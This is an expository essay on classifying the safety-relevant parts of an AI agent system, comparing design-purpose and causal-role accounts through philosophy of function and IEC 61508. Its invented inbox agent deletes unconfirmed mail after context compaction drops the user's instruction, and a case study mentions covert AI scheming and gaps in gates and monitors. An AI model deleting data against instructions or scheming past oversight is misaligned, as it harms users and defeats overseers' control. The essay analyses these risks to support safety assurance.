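# Which parts of an AI agent system are safety-relevant: design purpose and causal role

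## The parts of an AI agent system and why they are classified

An AI agent system is a generative AI model, usually a large language model, together with the software that lets it act on other systems by reading files, running commands, or sending and deleting messages. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as at least one model plus scaffolding software that equips the model with tools. The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, feeds the model its input, runs its tool calls and stores its state. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms.

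A component, or part, is any element of the system that someone can change separately, such as the model, a tool, a monitor or the code that trims old history. Developers add some parts to keep the system from doing harm. They add others to make it cheaper, faster or easier to read, but some of those also affect whether the system does harm. Anyone who wants to call the system safe has to decide which parts to examine first. These are the safety-relevant parts, and people disagree about what makes a part safety-relevant.

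### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and returns text. To open a mailbox, it has to request a tool, and the scaffold carries out the request, as FAU's university page *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first assembles the context, which is everything the model will read on this call: general instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request and the record of what has happened so far. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call. If it's a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a reply with no tool call.

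*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent the same way in symbols, as a model *M*, a set of tools *T* = {*t*₁, …, *t*ₖ} and a loop. At step *i* the agent observes a state *s*ᵢ, which includes the conversation history, generates an action *a*ᵢ = (*t*, args) that names a tool and its arguments, and receives an observation *o*ᵢ. Since *a*ᵢ depends on *s*ᵢ, any part that rewrites the history can change every later action, even if it never calls a tool.

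Some parts of an agent system rewrite the conversation history because a long history takes a lot of computation to process and fills the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can handle in one call (a token is a word or a piece of one). Codex resends the whole conversation on each call. If an agent reads 200 emails, one per loop, and each adds 500 tokens, the last call carries 100,000 tokens and the 200 calls together carry about ten million. The total grows with the square of the number of steps. Bolin notes that prompt caching, which reuses the computation already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, makes the computation grow roughly linearly instead. Caching doesn't shorten the history, so it can still outgrow the context window.

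The usual remedy is context compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the older history with something much shorter. Codex users once had to type a command to trigger it, but it now runs automatically when the token count passes a limit. Part of the replacement is encrypted, so a developer cannot read all of it to check which instructions survived. Compaction is common. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports it in all five coding-agent scaffolds it covers, and the loop in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) checks after every tool result whether the context has grown long enough to need it. It is still a design choice, and the smallest agent that Barbaste and colleagues examined, about 100 lines of code, lets the history grow.

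### The inbox agent

In an invented example, a user asks an email agent to sort her inbox and suggest what to throw away, and adds, "do not delete until I confirm". This is a standing instruction, a rule given to an agent in its context that holds for the rest of the session. The system in this example has eight parts.

| Part | What it does | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the context and proposes the next action | To sort the mail |
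| Standing instruction | Tells the model, in words, to wait for confirmation | To prevent unwanted deletions |
| Compactor | Replaces older history with a short summary | To save tokens |
| Email tool | Reads, moves and deletes messages | To act on the mailbox |
| Approval gate | Holds a deletion until the user has confirmed it | To block unconfirmed deletions |
| Monitor | Reports suspicious actions after the agent has taken them | To expose misbehaviour |
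| Response cache | Returns a stored answer when a request recurs | To save cost |
| Display formatter | Lays out results on the screen | To make them readable |

The standing instruction and the approval gate express the same rule, one as text and the other as code. The instruction works only if it is still in the context and the model follows it, while the gate stays in place even if the context is summarized. Developers have been moving rules from text into code. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes permissions as constraints that would otherwise sit in prompts and that the scaffold instead enforces while the agent runs. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) calls a system an agent harness only if it has at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. By that standard, the inbox agent qualifies only because of its gate.

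Gates can miss some actions, though. Bolin mentions that the Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides, so tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The inbox agent's gate could have the same weakness if it checked single deletions but not, for example, a command that empties a folder.

The inbox agent's monitor is also of a familiar type, the reactive monitor. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) object in *ProbGuard* that existing monitors for agents mostly react, catching a violation when it is imminent or has already happened.

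Published descriptions of agents already classify their parts. Barbaste and colleagues divide a scaffold into seven subsystems, and they place compaction under "Memory & context", separate from "Safety & permissions". de Macedo likewise lists context management and control mechanisms as separate elements. Neither work claims that its categories show which parts can cause harm. But a safety team that used them to decide what to check would examine only the parts labeled as safety and overlook the compactor.

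### Hazards, assurance and scope

A hazard is a specified harmful event or state that the system could bring about. For the inbox agent, one hazard is that the agent deletes a message the user has not confirmed for deletion. The description needs to be specific because "something goes wrong with the mail" is too vague to test.

ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the international standard for this vocabulary, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore always applies to a claim, which in the standard's sense sets limits on some property, for some duration, under stated conditions. "Our agent is safe" is too vague because it specifies none of these. A claim about the inbox agent could be that it will make fewer than one unconfirmed deletion in 10,000 sessions over the next three months, with this model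 and this scaffold.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and it later spread to other industries where failure can kill. They stress that a proper safety case runs from the start of development until the system is retired, and they criticise much of the recent work on advanced AI for making the safety case only at release. This matters for agents because their developers constantly change models, tools and prompts. Ma and colleagues observe that each change moves the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, so rules that suited the agent at launch gradually stop suiting it.

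The assurance scope is the set of parts, interfaces and changes for which someone must produce and maintain evidence of safety. Classifying a part as safety-relevant puts it in this scope.

### What the classification decides

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through an example in which a fictional firm, RobotCorp, makes robots that share a workplace with people and wants an AI agent to write their code. The concern is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims of its own. The assured boundary contains Google's Gemini 2.5 model as RobotCorp has configured it, its scaffold and permissions, the mechanisms that monitor the generated code, the robot updates that limit the damage if bad code gets through, and the monitoring of the firm's other systems. The environment, which RobotCorp relies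 on but does not assure, contains the internet, the law, the firm's corporate functions and the base model as Google supplies it.

Parts inside the boundary need tests and documentation, and they fall under change control, meaning that nobody may alter them without checking the safety argument again. RobotCorp's claim lasts three months, and if the firm moves from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6 in that time, the new instance must pass revalidation before it can merge code into the product again. Testing the model alone is not enough, because the scaffold, tools, memory and accumulated context might add a capacity for stealth that the evaluated model lacked. Barrett and colleagues list this as an open objection to the case and rate its severity as high.

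Classification also determines what a buyer can demand of suppliers. RobotCorp starts from a safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for its internal use of the model, and finds that it transfers badly because the argument depends on oversight inside Google that a customer does not get with the model. Barrett and colleagues want developers to state their models' conditions of use and known failure modes, and to provide test results tied to an identified configuration, as suppliers in other safety-critical industries do. NIST asked the public which documents from the developers of models "and their associated components" would help the firms that build agents on top of them.

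The same mechanism applies to the inbox agent, though the stakes are smaller. If the compactor is outside the scope, a developer can shorten its summaries to save money, and no rule requires anyone to rerun the deletion tests. If every part is inside the scope, a new font in the display formatter requires the same paperwork as a new model, and the team will spend some of its limited time on font changes.

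### Which sense of "safety"

In engineering, a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from this definition and trace how discussions of AI have widened it. It now also covers new kinds of harm, such as biased hiring systems, the erosion of democratic institutions and human extinction, and milder harms, such as low mood or compulsive use of an app. They do not say whether the change is for the better. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems, with no special status for catastrophes.

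The engineering sense is more useful for classifying parts, provided a person's stored data counts as property so that it covers lost mail. This is partly for convenience, because a wider sense adds more hazards and therefore more parts that might contribute to one. The display formatter has no obvious bearing on lost mail, but it could well affect compulsive checking of the inbox. The narrow sense still requires judgement because, as Fearnley and Habli note, the acceptable level of risk is a value judgement that varies by industry and application.

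### Three questions and two tests

What a part is for, whether it affects safety, and how much scrutiny it deserves are separate questions. People arguing about classification often conflate them, going from "nobody built this for safety" to "it has no bearing on safety" to "we needn't test it". The email tool's purpose is to act on the mailbox, but it also bears on the hazard, since the agent couldn't delete any messages without it. How much scrutiny it deserves depends on further facts. If the mail provider keeps deleted messages for thirty days, a mistake is an annoyance the user can undo in a few clicks, and a light check may be enough. ISO also treats this question of degree separately, using integrity levels, which it links to risk analysis.

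One could reasonably hold that the answer to the first question settles the second, but this view needs an argument, and it is one of the two tests in dispute.

On the design-purpose account, a part is safety-relevant if someone designed or kept it to prevent or reduce harm. On the causal-role account, a part is safety-relevant if changes in its behaviour make enough difference to a hazard. These accounts correspond to the selected-effects and causal-role theories of function in philosophy. The approval gate is safety-relevant on both accounts, because someone built it to stop unconfirmed deletions and its failure would let them through. The display formatter is not safety-relevant to the hazard of lost mail on either account.

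The design-purpose and causal-role accounts classify the compactor differently. Suppose the agent has read 150 messages and the compactor summarises the session so far. The summary keeps the list of messages to delete but drops the words "do not delete until I confirm", a kind of loss that has happened in real agents. On the next call, the model proposes deleting every message on the list. If the gate catches every such call, no messages are deleted. If the deletion takes a route that the gate does not cover, the messages are lost, and a compactor that copied the user's instructions word for word could have saved them. So when the gate is imperfect, the compactor can count as safety-relevant on the causal-role account. It does not count on the design-purpose account, because its builder wanted to save tokens.

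The monitor's classifications are the reverse. It is safety-relevant under the design-purpose account because its builder installed it for safety. Under the causal-role account, it is not relevant to the hazard as specified, a single unconfirmed deletion, because it reports a deletion only after it has happened. Without the monitor, the agent would delete the same first message at the same moment. If the hazard were instead that the agent empties the mailbox over an afternoon, the monitor would be safety-relevant under the causal-role account too, since a report after the first lost message would give the user time to stop the rest.

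## Two theories of function: selected effects and causal roles

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Biologists regard pumping as its function and the sound as a by-product, though the same beating muscle produces both. Usefulness doesn't explain the difference, because doctors can use the sound to detect a leaking valve. Similarly, the inbox agent's compactor saves tokens but sometimes drops an instruction. A team that calls the saving its function and the loss a side effect needs a reason for the distinction.

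Carl Hempel, whose 1959 essay opened the modern debate, proposed that a part's function is the effect that keeps the organism in proper working order. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objected that this is nearly circular, since a thing is in working order when it can perform its functions. Ernest Nagel instead based function on necessity, arguing that chlorophyll has the function of enabling photosynthesis because plants can't photosynthesize without it. Cummins replied that a person's left kidney has the function of clearing waste from the blood even though the right kidney can do that alone.

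### Selected effects

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed a formula that avoids both problems. The function of X is Z if (a) X is there because it does Z, and (b) Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump, not because they thump. Godfrey-Smith (1993) judged in *Functions* that Wright's article had decisively re-oriented the debate, and that much of the later literature had been refining his idea, even where its writers denied it.

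Taken literally, the formula counts too many effects as functions. In 1976, Christopher Boorse gave the example of a laboratory hose that leaks chlorine gas, which knocks out the scientist before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it knocked him out, but nobody would call that its function. The word "because" was also a problem. Wright did not want "X is there because it does Z" to mean that earlier Xs did Z, and Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, complained that Wright never explained how a fact about what X does now could cause X to be there now.

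Millikan and Karen Neander took the "because" to be historical. Neander defended this view, the selected-effects theory, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). Her definition, quoted in Buller's survey of such theories, is roughly that a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that type of part. Animals whose hearts pumped better left more offspring, so the genes for building such hearts spread. The thumping accompanied the pumping but didn't affect how many offspring the animals left, so it isn't a function of the heart.

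Garson, in *Functions and Populations*, uses zebra stripes as an example. Tsetse flies avoid landing on striped surfaces, so striped zebras out-reproduced plain ones, and deterring flies helps explain why zebras have stripes now. For Garson, selection explains how common stripes are among zebras, while a particular zebra's stripes come from its own genes and development. Cummins made a similar point in 1975 but drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that selection can remove unsuccessful genetic plans but cannot create new ones, so what an organ does never explains why an animal has it. He still allowed that selection explains why animals with a given plan are still around, which makes his view closer to Garson's than it sounds.

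Millikan wanted a definition of function that would cover words, customs and tools as well as organs. Roughly, a thing A has F as its "proper function" (proper in the old sense of "its own") in either of two cases. In the first, A is a copy of earlier things that did F, and A exists because they did F. In the second, A is produced by a device whose function is to get F done and which normally does so by producing things like A. A's function is then derived.

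Garson thinks the emphasis on copying is arbitrary. Neurons have no offspring, but some outlast others because of what they do, and he holds that this is enough to give them functions. On his generalized theory, a trait's functions are the activities that led it to be copied more often than its rivals in a population or to outlast them ("differential retention"). Learning by trial and error counts as differential retention. If an infant discovers that a piercing cry brings its father sooner than a mild one and so keeps using the piercing cry, bringing the father is a function of that cry. One could try to extend this to neural network training, which also keeps some dispositions and discards others.

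### Causal roles

Cummins argued that functions explain how a larger system does what it does. He rejected his predecessors' assumption that stating a thing's function explains why the thing is there. An assembly line, for example, can make a product because each worker or machine can do a simpler task and the tasks happen in the right order. Of the many things a worker can do, his function on the line is the one that helps explain how the line can make the product.

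His definition can be written with *x* for a part and *s* for the system that contains it. The function of *x* in *s* is to φ, relative to an analysis *A* of the capacity of *s* to ψ, if and only if:

- *x* is capable of φ-ing in *s*, and
- *A* appropriately and adequately accounts for the capacity of *s* to ψ, in part by appealing to the capacity of *x* to φ.

For the heart, φ is pumping and ψ is the circulatory system's transport of food, oxygen and waste.

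The definition doesn't refer to history or require ψ to be good for anyone. Cummins considers pigeons for which flying is no longer useful, or has even become a handicap. Biologists would still say that the wings enable them to fly, because flight is a capacity that needs explaining whether or not it helps them.

This means that ψ can be a hazard. Let *s* be the inbox agent and let ψ be deleting mail without the user's confirmation. An analysis of how the agent can do this will include the facts that the compactor can drop a standing instruction, that the model acts on whatever text is left, and that the gate misses some routes. Relative to this analysis, dropping instructions is a causal-role function of the compactor. Calling that a function sounds perverse, but the classification works just as well with the word "contribution".

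### Function and accident

The selected-effects theory separates a trait's functions from its accidental effects by which effects made the difference to ancestors' survival and reproduction. The heart's function is to pump rather than to thump, because our ancestors would have done just as well with a silent heart that pumped but would have died with one that only thumped. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, doubt that selection can support this distinction. They describe selection as a passive filter that only blocks or passes traits organisms have already produced by their own work, and argue that it supplies no criterion for telling proper functions from incidental ones. Comparisons like the one with the silent heart do seem to supply a criterion, but applying it takes evidence about ancestors that biologists often don't have.

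On the causal-role theory, a part's function depends on which capacity someone wants to explain. Cummins saw the danger in this and tested it with a deliberately silly analysis. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own noise, the noises add up to a general circulatory noise, and the heart provides the beat. This is all true, and it seems to make producing a throbbing sound a function of the heart. Cummins replied that such an analysis is hardly worth giving, because it only adds small noises into a bigger one. In his view, an analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' abilities are than the system's, the more they differ in kind from the system's, and the more the explanation depends on how the parts are organized. He admitted that this is a difference of degree, with no sharp line.

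Unconfirmed deletion meets his standard well. None of the inbox agent's parts has the job of deleting mail against the user's wishes. The deletion happens only when a shortened summary, a proposal from the model and a gap in the gate coincide, so the explanation depends mostly on how the parts are organized.

### Malfunction

Millikan's main argument against purely present-day theories is that things can have functions they can't perform. A can opener too defective to open any can is still a can opener. A diseased heart may be unable to pump, but its function is still to pump. On Cummins's definition, a part must be able to do something for that to be its function, so the broken opener has no can-opening function that it fails to perform. Millikan points out that a piece of driftwood can look exactly like an oar without being one, so resembling working openers doesn't give the broken opener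 their function either.

The selected effects theory can explain how a trait malfunctions. As Garson explains, whether a trait has a function depends on its past, but its ability to perform that function depends on its present state. He contrasts this with the "minimal" sense of function, which covers whatever activities a structure makes possible. In the minimal sense, a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend isn't malfunctioning, because the injury has only changed what it can do.

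Cummins discusses such cases in a footnote. Someone may intend a device to prevent accidents although it cannot do so, as with a monitor that detects nothing, and he allows that in some contexts it would be proper to call preventing accidents its function. He set designers' intentions aside because the things scientists most want to analyse, such as brains and societies, either have no designer or have drifted away from what anyone intended. That reason is fair in biology but much weaker for software, because we can often ask the developers what they intended.

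In 2000 Paul Sheldon Davies argued that selected functions leave no room for malfunction either. His argument depends on what makes parts "of the same type". All peppered moths have coloured wings, but selection favoured a particular colour. Wings of every colour therefore form a generic type, and wings of the successful colour form a narrower selected type. If the function belongs to the generic type, the unsuccessful variants have it too, which is wrong. If it belongs to the selected type, only wings with the successful property have it. By the same reasoning, a heart that cannot pump lacks the successful property, so it falls outside the selected type, has no selected function and can't malfunction.

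A defender of selected effects can reply that a heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed did have the property. Davies gives no argument that a heart must keep the property to stay in the type, so on this reply his argument applies only to hearts that never worked, such as those malformed before birth. Doctors treat these as malfunctions too, so the defender needs a further reply for these cases.

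A fuller reply is to reject the choice between the two types. A malformed heart descends from working hearts and was built by the same kind of process that builds them. A type defined by these facts can include malformed hearts while excluding rival variants. Millikan's derived functions give a similar result, because a process whose function is to get blood pumped by producing hearts will sometimes operate in abnormal conditions and produce a heart that can't pump. This seems enough to answer Davies, though it makes the theory of types much more complicated than "whatever earlier hearts did".

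Defenders of causal roles can also look for a standard of failure. Anatomists identify hearts by structure and ancestry, so a heart that cannot pump is still a heart, and they can compare it with what hearts usually contribute. But that comparison comes from outside the causal analysis. Similarly, an analysis of the inbox agent could show that the gate lets through three deletions in every hundred, which would be a failure only if someone had written a requirement that ruled it out.

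### New items and leftovers

Millikan accepts a strange consequence of her view. If a cosmic accident assembled an exact double of you, the organ in its chest would pump blood but have no proper function, because it would have the wrong history. She compares it to fool's gold, which looks like gold, and adds that nothing so complex has ever arisen without a history of selection.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon raise a case that is harder to dismiss, in which a beneficial trait appears by mutation. The first animal with the trait benefits from it, yet on the selected-effects theory the trait seems to have no function until a later generation. They also note that William Harvey identified the function of the heart two centuries before Darwin, without knowing about natural selection.

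Millikan has a good answer to the objection about Harvey. Her definition is theoretical, like the definition of water as H₂O, and people could recognize water long before they knew any chemistry. Neander supports the same theory by a different method. Her 1991 paper defends it as conceptual analysis, an account of what people mean by a term. Millikan considers conceptual analysis confused.

Millikan's theory explains the functions of newly invented tools mainly through derived functions. She holds that a can opener built on a wholly new principle is a can opener even if it resembles no earlier one, and even if it doesn't open cans. She also cites the train brake that Christopher Robin made out of "a string sort of thing", which he thought a very good brake although it hadn't worked yet. On her account, a person's intentions have functions, and what the person makes gets its function from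 those intentions. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, argues that every selected-effects theory needs functions of this sort. The causal-role theory doesn't need them, because a new part has a function as soon as its abilities help explain what the system can do.

Relying on history also causes a problem for traits that no longer do what they were selected for. Ostriches have wings because their ancestors flew, but it would be odd to conclude that the function of an ostrich's wings is flight. Later versions of the selected-effects theory therefore count only recent selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe one proposal that defines the recent period as the time a useless trait would take to start regressing. Under this proposal, a trait that made no contribution during that period has lost its function.

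### Theories that count too much

Clouds produce rain, and rain keeps the soil moist enough for plants. On Cummins's definition, making rain is arguably a function of clouds relative to an analysis of the water cycle. Millikan agrees that clouds function as rain producers but denies that they have any purpose.

Selected-effects theories can also assign functions too widely. On a beach, softer rocks wear away and harder ones remain, so hardness explains why the remaining rocks are there. If differential retention is enough for a function, then resisting erosion is a function of a rock's hardness, and a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection happens only in populations, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that rocks on a beach don't do this. Neander offered the counterexample of a pile of rocks that grind against each other. Garson then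 required each member to interact with many others, and critics responded with rockfalls and a rock tumbler. He now requires the members to affect one another through their use of a common resource, as animals do at a water hole, which excludes rocks because they use no such resource.

Going back to copying would not remove the problem, as Garson shows with two examples from other philosophers. Clay crystals can probably undergo a kind of natural selection as they grow and split, and one can imagine a faulty machine that duplicates smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Few people would say that a crystal malfunctions when it fails to split. So each theory needs a restriction beyond its basic definition. Garson looks for one based on facts about the world, because he wants functions to be independent of anyone's interests. Cummins's restriction is based on how interesting an explanation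 is, which depends at least partly on what someone wants to know.

### How much of the human genome is functional?

In 2012 the ENCODE project, a large international effort to catalogue the working elements of human DNA, reported that it had assigned biochemical functions to about 80% of the genome. Many biologists had thought most of the genome was "junk", so the figure made news and started an argument about the word "function".

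ENCODE counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it encoded a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or if it showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as a bound protein. Critics objected that a protein can bind to DNA without affecting the organism. They preferred to look for signs of selection. If a sequence matters, animals with harmful mutations in it leave fewer descendants, so it changes more slowly over generations than a sequence that doesn't matter. In 2014 Chris Rands and colleagues used this method to estimate that selection currently constrains 8.2% of the human genome. Of the genome's roughly three billion letters, about 2.4 billion are functional by ENCODE's criterion and about 250 million by the selection criterion.

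Garson cites the dispute as a case of biologists conflating two senses of "function", the one that allows for malfunction and the minimal one. Cummins's definition requires more than that DNA binds a protein. The binding must also help explain a capacity of the cell or the organism, so the 80% is not a causal-role count in his sense. A proper causal-role count might be far below 80%, and nobody could begin it without first choosing which capacities to explain.

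The eight parts of the inbox agent show the same spread on a small scale. Three have a safety purpose: the standing instruction, the approval gate and the monitor. At least five can help cause or prevent an unconfirmed deletion: the model, the instruction, the compactor, the email tool and the gate. All eight do something, so the loose criterion would count even the display formatter as "functional". That count has very little bearing on the causal-role account, which starts from a stated hazard.

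### Artefacts

Because natural selection did not produce the compactor, a historical theory of artefact function has to appeal to something else, usually designers' intentions, the copying of earlier artefacts, or users' decisions to keep what serves them.

Cummins thought that a function can explain why an artefact is there, though not why an organ is. We can explain a sundial's upright pointer by saying that it casts a shadow that shows the time, because that was the maker's reason for putting it there. Strictly, he adds, the pointer is there because the maker believed it would cast a shadow, and that belief could be false. In the case he gives that comes closest to a function causing a thing's presence, a designer sees a similar thing doing the job in a similar system, concludes that it will work again, and installs one. This closely resembles the copying in Millikan's definition, except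 that it happens through a designer.

An advantage of defining function by the designer's intentions is that brand-new things and things that fail to work can still have functions. But the definition is too permissive, since a designer can intend a lucky charm to stop a flood. A part of a large software project may also have had dozens of authors with different aims.

Beth Preston explains artefact function in terms of copying instead. Manufacturers go on making spoons because earlier spoons did certain tasks well, and on her view those tasks are the spoon's proper functions, whatever a particular maker had in mind. She also recognizes system functions, which are roughly the same as Cummins's functions. A newly invented prototype has only a system function until people begin to reproduce it for what it does. Engineers would find this hard to accept, since they would naturally say that the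 prototype of a new brake has the function of braking. Amulets are a different problem. People have copied them for centuries for protection that presumably none has ever provided, so their function can't be based on past success. Preston calls such cases phantom functions.

Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tried to combine the candidates in *Technical Functions* (2010). They call their theory ICE, for its intentional, causal-role and evolutionary elements, and they build it on the idea of a use plan, a series of actions by which someone uses an artefact to reach a goal. A person is justified in ascribing a capacity to an artefact as its function if the following conditions hold:

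- The person believes that the artefact has the capacity, and that the use plan succeeds partly because of it.
- The person can justify these beliefs, for example from engineering knowledge or test results.
- Those who developed the plan chose the artefact for that capacity and communicated the plan to others.

On this theory, a broken device can keep its function, because the belief that it works can be justified even if it is false. The flood-stopping charm has no such function, because the belief that it works isn't justified. The plan for the compactor is to switch it on so that long sessions stay affordable, and this plan relies on its capacity to shorten the history. Nobody's plan includes dropping instructions, so that isn't a function, however often it happens.

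### When a part acquires a new use

Things often end up with uses they weren't made for. Biologists call this exaptation or co-option, and the standard example is feathers, which probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly. Similarly, factories first made pipe cleaners for smokers and now make many of them for children's crafts.

Cummins imagines a stone fragment that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic and stuck there upright. Local people have used it for centuries to tell the time. He accepts that standard use can give a thing a function, so the fragment may well have the function of a sundial pointer. But that function doesn't explain how the fragment got there.

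Suppose something similar happens to the inbox agent's response cache, which developers added to save money. After an incident, an engineer uses the stored answers to reconstruct what the agent did, then finds and closes the route that the gate had missed. A year later caching no longer saves any money, and the team keeps the cache running only because investigators want the record. If the original designers' intentions determine the function, the cache still has no safety function. If retention determines it, the cache gained a safety function when the team decided to keep it for that reason. On the causal-role theory, the cache has had a safety function since the first investigation, provided the capacity in question is the team's ability to find and fix faults.

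Like the retention view, the design-purpose account of safety relevance counts parts that someone kept for safety, so it includes the cache after a year. This makes the account more plausible but harder to apply. A design document can show why developers added a part, but their reason for keeping it may not be written down.

Retention can also give one part two conflicting functions. Garson accepts this for living things. Antibodies evolved to attack foreign particles, but selection within one body might give some of them the function of attacking healthy tissue. If a team tests several compactors and keeps the one that best combines short summaries with preserved instructions, it has selected that compactor for both effects. Preserving instructions is then one of the compactor's functions, so it malfunctions when it drops "do not delete until I confirm". A compactor kept only because it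 was cheap could drop the same words without malfunctioning.

### Pluralism

Many philosophers have concluded that the two theories answer different questions. Millikan suggests using ordinary English to tell them apart. Her theory concerns "the function of" a thing, such as the heart, and Cummins's concerns what a thing "functions as", as when a rock functions as a paperweight. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, likewise separates a minimal notion of function from a "normal-proper" one and argues that scientists use both to explain how bodies and brains operate. She thinks that neither notion is the one Cummins originally defined.

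The two theories also fit together, despite the disputes between their defenders. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, proposes that a trait's proper functions (its selected effects) are the causal roles it would have in a Cummins-style explanation of its ancestors' fitness. To find out what selection favoured hearts for, a biologist first has to work out what hearts contributed to the animals that had them.

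Pluralists disagree about where each theory applies. Some assign a theory to each discipline, such as selected effects to evolutionary biology and causal roles to physiology. Others expect to find both within a single discipline. Pluralists can still reject some definitions. Garson accepts that the word "function" has more than one sense, but he holds that only selected effects in nature fit the sense in which a function explains why a trait exists and the trait can malfunction.

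If pluralism is right, a theory of function doesn't by itself settle which parts of a system matter for safety. On the selected-effects theory, dropping instructions may well not be the compactor's function, but that is no reason to leave it out of a safety review. The theory explains why the compactor is there, while reviewers need to know what could cause an unconfirmed deletion. Likewise, a causal analysis can show that the gate contributes nothing to preventing deletions without settling whether its builders owe the user a gate that works. A person could accept Millikan's theory of function in full and still use the causal-role account to decide which parts to examine, so the choice between the two accounts of safety relevance needs its own arguments.

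## The case for classifying by design purpose

The argument for the design-purpose account starts from what people need a classification for:

1. A team must be able to classify a part before the system runs.
2. The classification must lead to someone who answers for the part.
3. A part must be able to fail at its job and still stay on the list.
4. Design purpose meets all three demands, so teams should classify by it.

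The argument leaves open whether every dangerous part has a safety purpose. A defender of causal roles will also want the list to include everything that can cause serious harm, and the compactor suggests that a list based on design purpose might not. So a team that classifies by purpose needs another way to catch parts like the compactor. Engineers of industrial safety systems have worked on this problem for decades.

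### Before the system runs

Much of the work that a classification triggers, such as design and testing, has to happen before launch. The inbox agent's developers know the approval gate's purpose before they build it, but they can't measure how many unconfirmed deletions it prevents until they have watched many sessions.

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software, follows this order. A team first analyses the hazards, then decides which safety functions it needs and how reliable each must be. It allocates those functions to particular systems and only then designs the systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard in 1998. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes it as the basis for separate standards in industries such as cars, railways and nuclear power.

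IEC (2004), an introductory guide, describes a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Workers lift the cover to clean the blade, which could injure them if it were still spinning. The hazard analysis leads to the requirement that when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then sets how reliably this must happen, based on how bad the injury could be and how often workers lift the cover. Engineers have to settle what the interlock must do and how reliably it must do it before they design it.

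This gives the design-purpose account less of an advantage than it seems to, because a hazard analysis is itself causal reasoning. In a draft of the standard's first part, IEC (1997) tells teams to work out the sequences of events that lead to each hazardous event and the components that contribute to it. A causal-role classification based on predictions can therefore also be ready before the system runs. But predictions about the compactor could be wrong, whereas the developers already know what they want the gate to do.

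### What IEC 61508 counts as safety-related

The 2010 edition defines a safety function as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for a specific hazardous event. A safety-related system is a "designated system" that implements the required safety functions and is intended to make them reliable enough. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reprints the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, quotes both definitions. The words "designated" and "intended" refer to what people decided, so a system can meet that part of the definition and still work badly.

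The category includes parts that don't look like safeguards. In the blade example, IEC counts the motor as part of the safety-related system, along with the switch, the circuit and the brake. The motor is there to spin the blade, but stopping the blade also depends on it, so the engineers give it a safety requirement too.

The same could happen to the compactor. If the inbox agent's team relies on the standing instruction as a safety function, the team has to require the compactor to preserve that instruction. This requirement gives the compactor a safety purpose, which makes it safety-relevant on the design-purpose account. If the team relies only on the gate, the compactor has no such requirement and is not safety-relevant on this account.

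In another respect, IEC's category is narrower than the design-purpose account. Heat-resistant insulation and a sensor that cuts the power can both protect a motor against overheating. IEC counts only the sensor as functional safety, because functional safety depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The design-purpose account would also include the insulation if someone chose it to prevent harm.

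### Who controls the label

If a part's safety relevance depends on how it is designated, whoever designates it can reduce their own duties. A developer could call the compactor a cost-saving feature, give it no safety requirement and never test what it drops. The same worry applies to EU law on AI, where many duties depend on the "intended purpose" that a provider states.

IEC's answer is to make manufacturers meet conditions before they can leave a system undesignated. A machine has an ordinary control system that runs it from day to day, and when that system fails, the safety systems may have to step in. A manufacturer may prefer not to designate the control system as safety-related. The 1997 draft allows this on four conditions, which the published standard keeps:

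- The manufacturer supports its claimed rate of dangerous failures with operating experience, a recognised reliability analysis or an industry database.
- It claims a rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.
- It identifies all the reasonably foreseeable dangerous ways the control system can fail, and takes them into account when it specifies the safety requirements.
- It keeps the control system separate from the safety systems and independent of them.

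A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is about one failure in eleven years of continuous running. A manufacturer must designate the control system as safety-related if it can't meet all four conditions or if it wants to claim a lower failure rate. It must then meet the duties that come with that designation.

Under a similar rule, the inbox agent's developer could leave the compactor undesignated, but would have to assume that it sometimes drops instructions and show that the gate works anyway. If the gate checks the summarised history for the user's confirmation, a bad summary could include a confirmation the user never gave, so the gate isn't independent of the compactor and the exemption doesn't apply.

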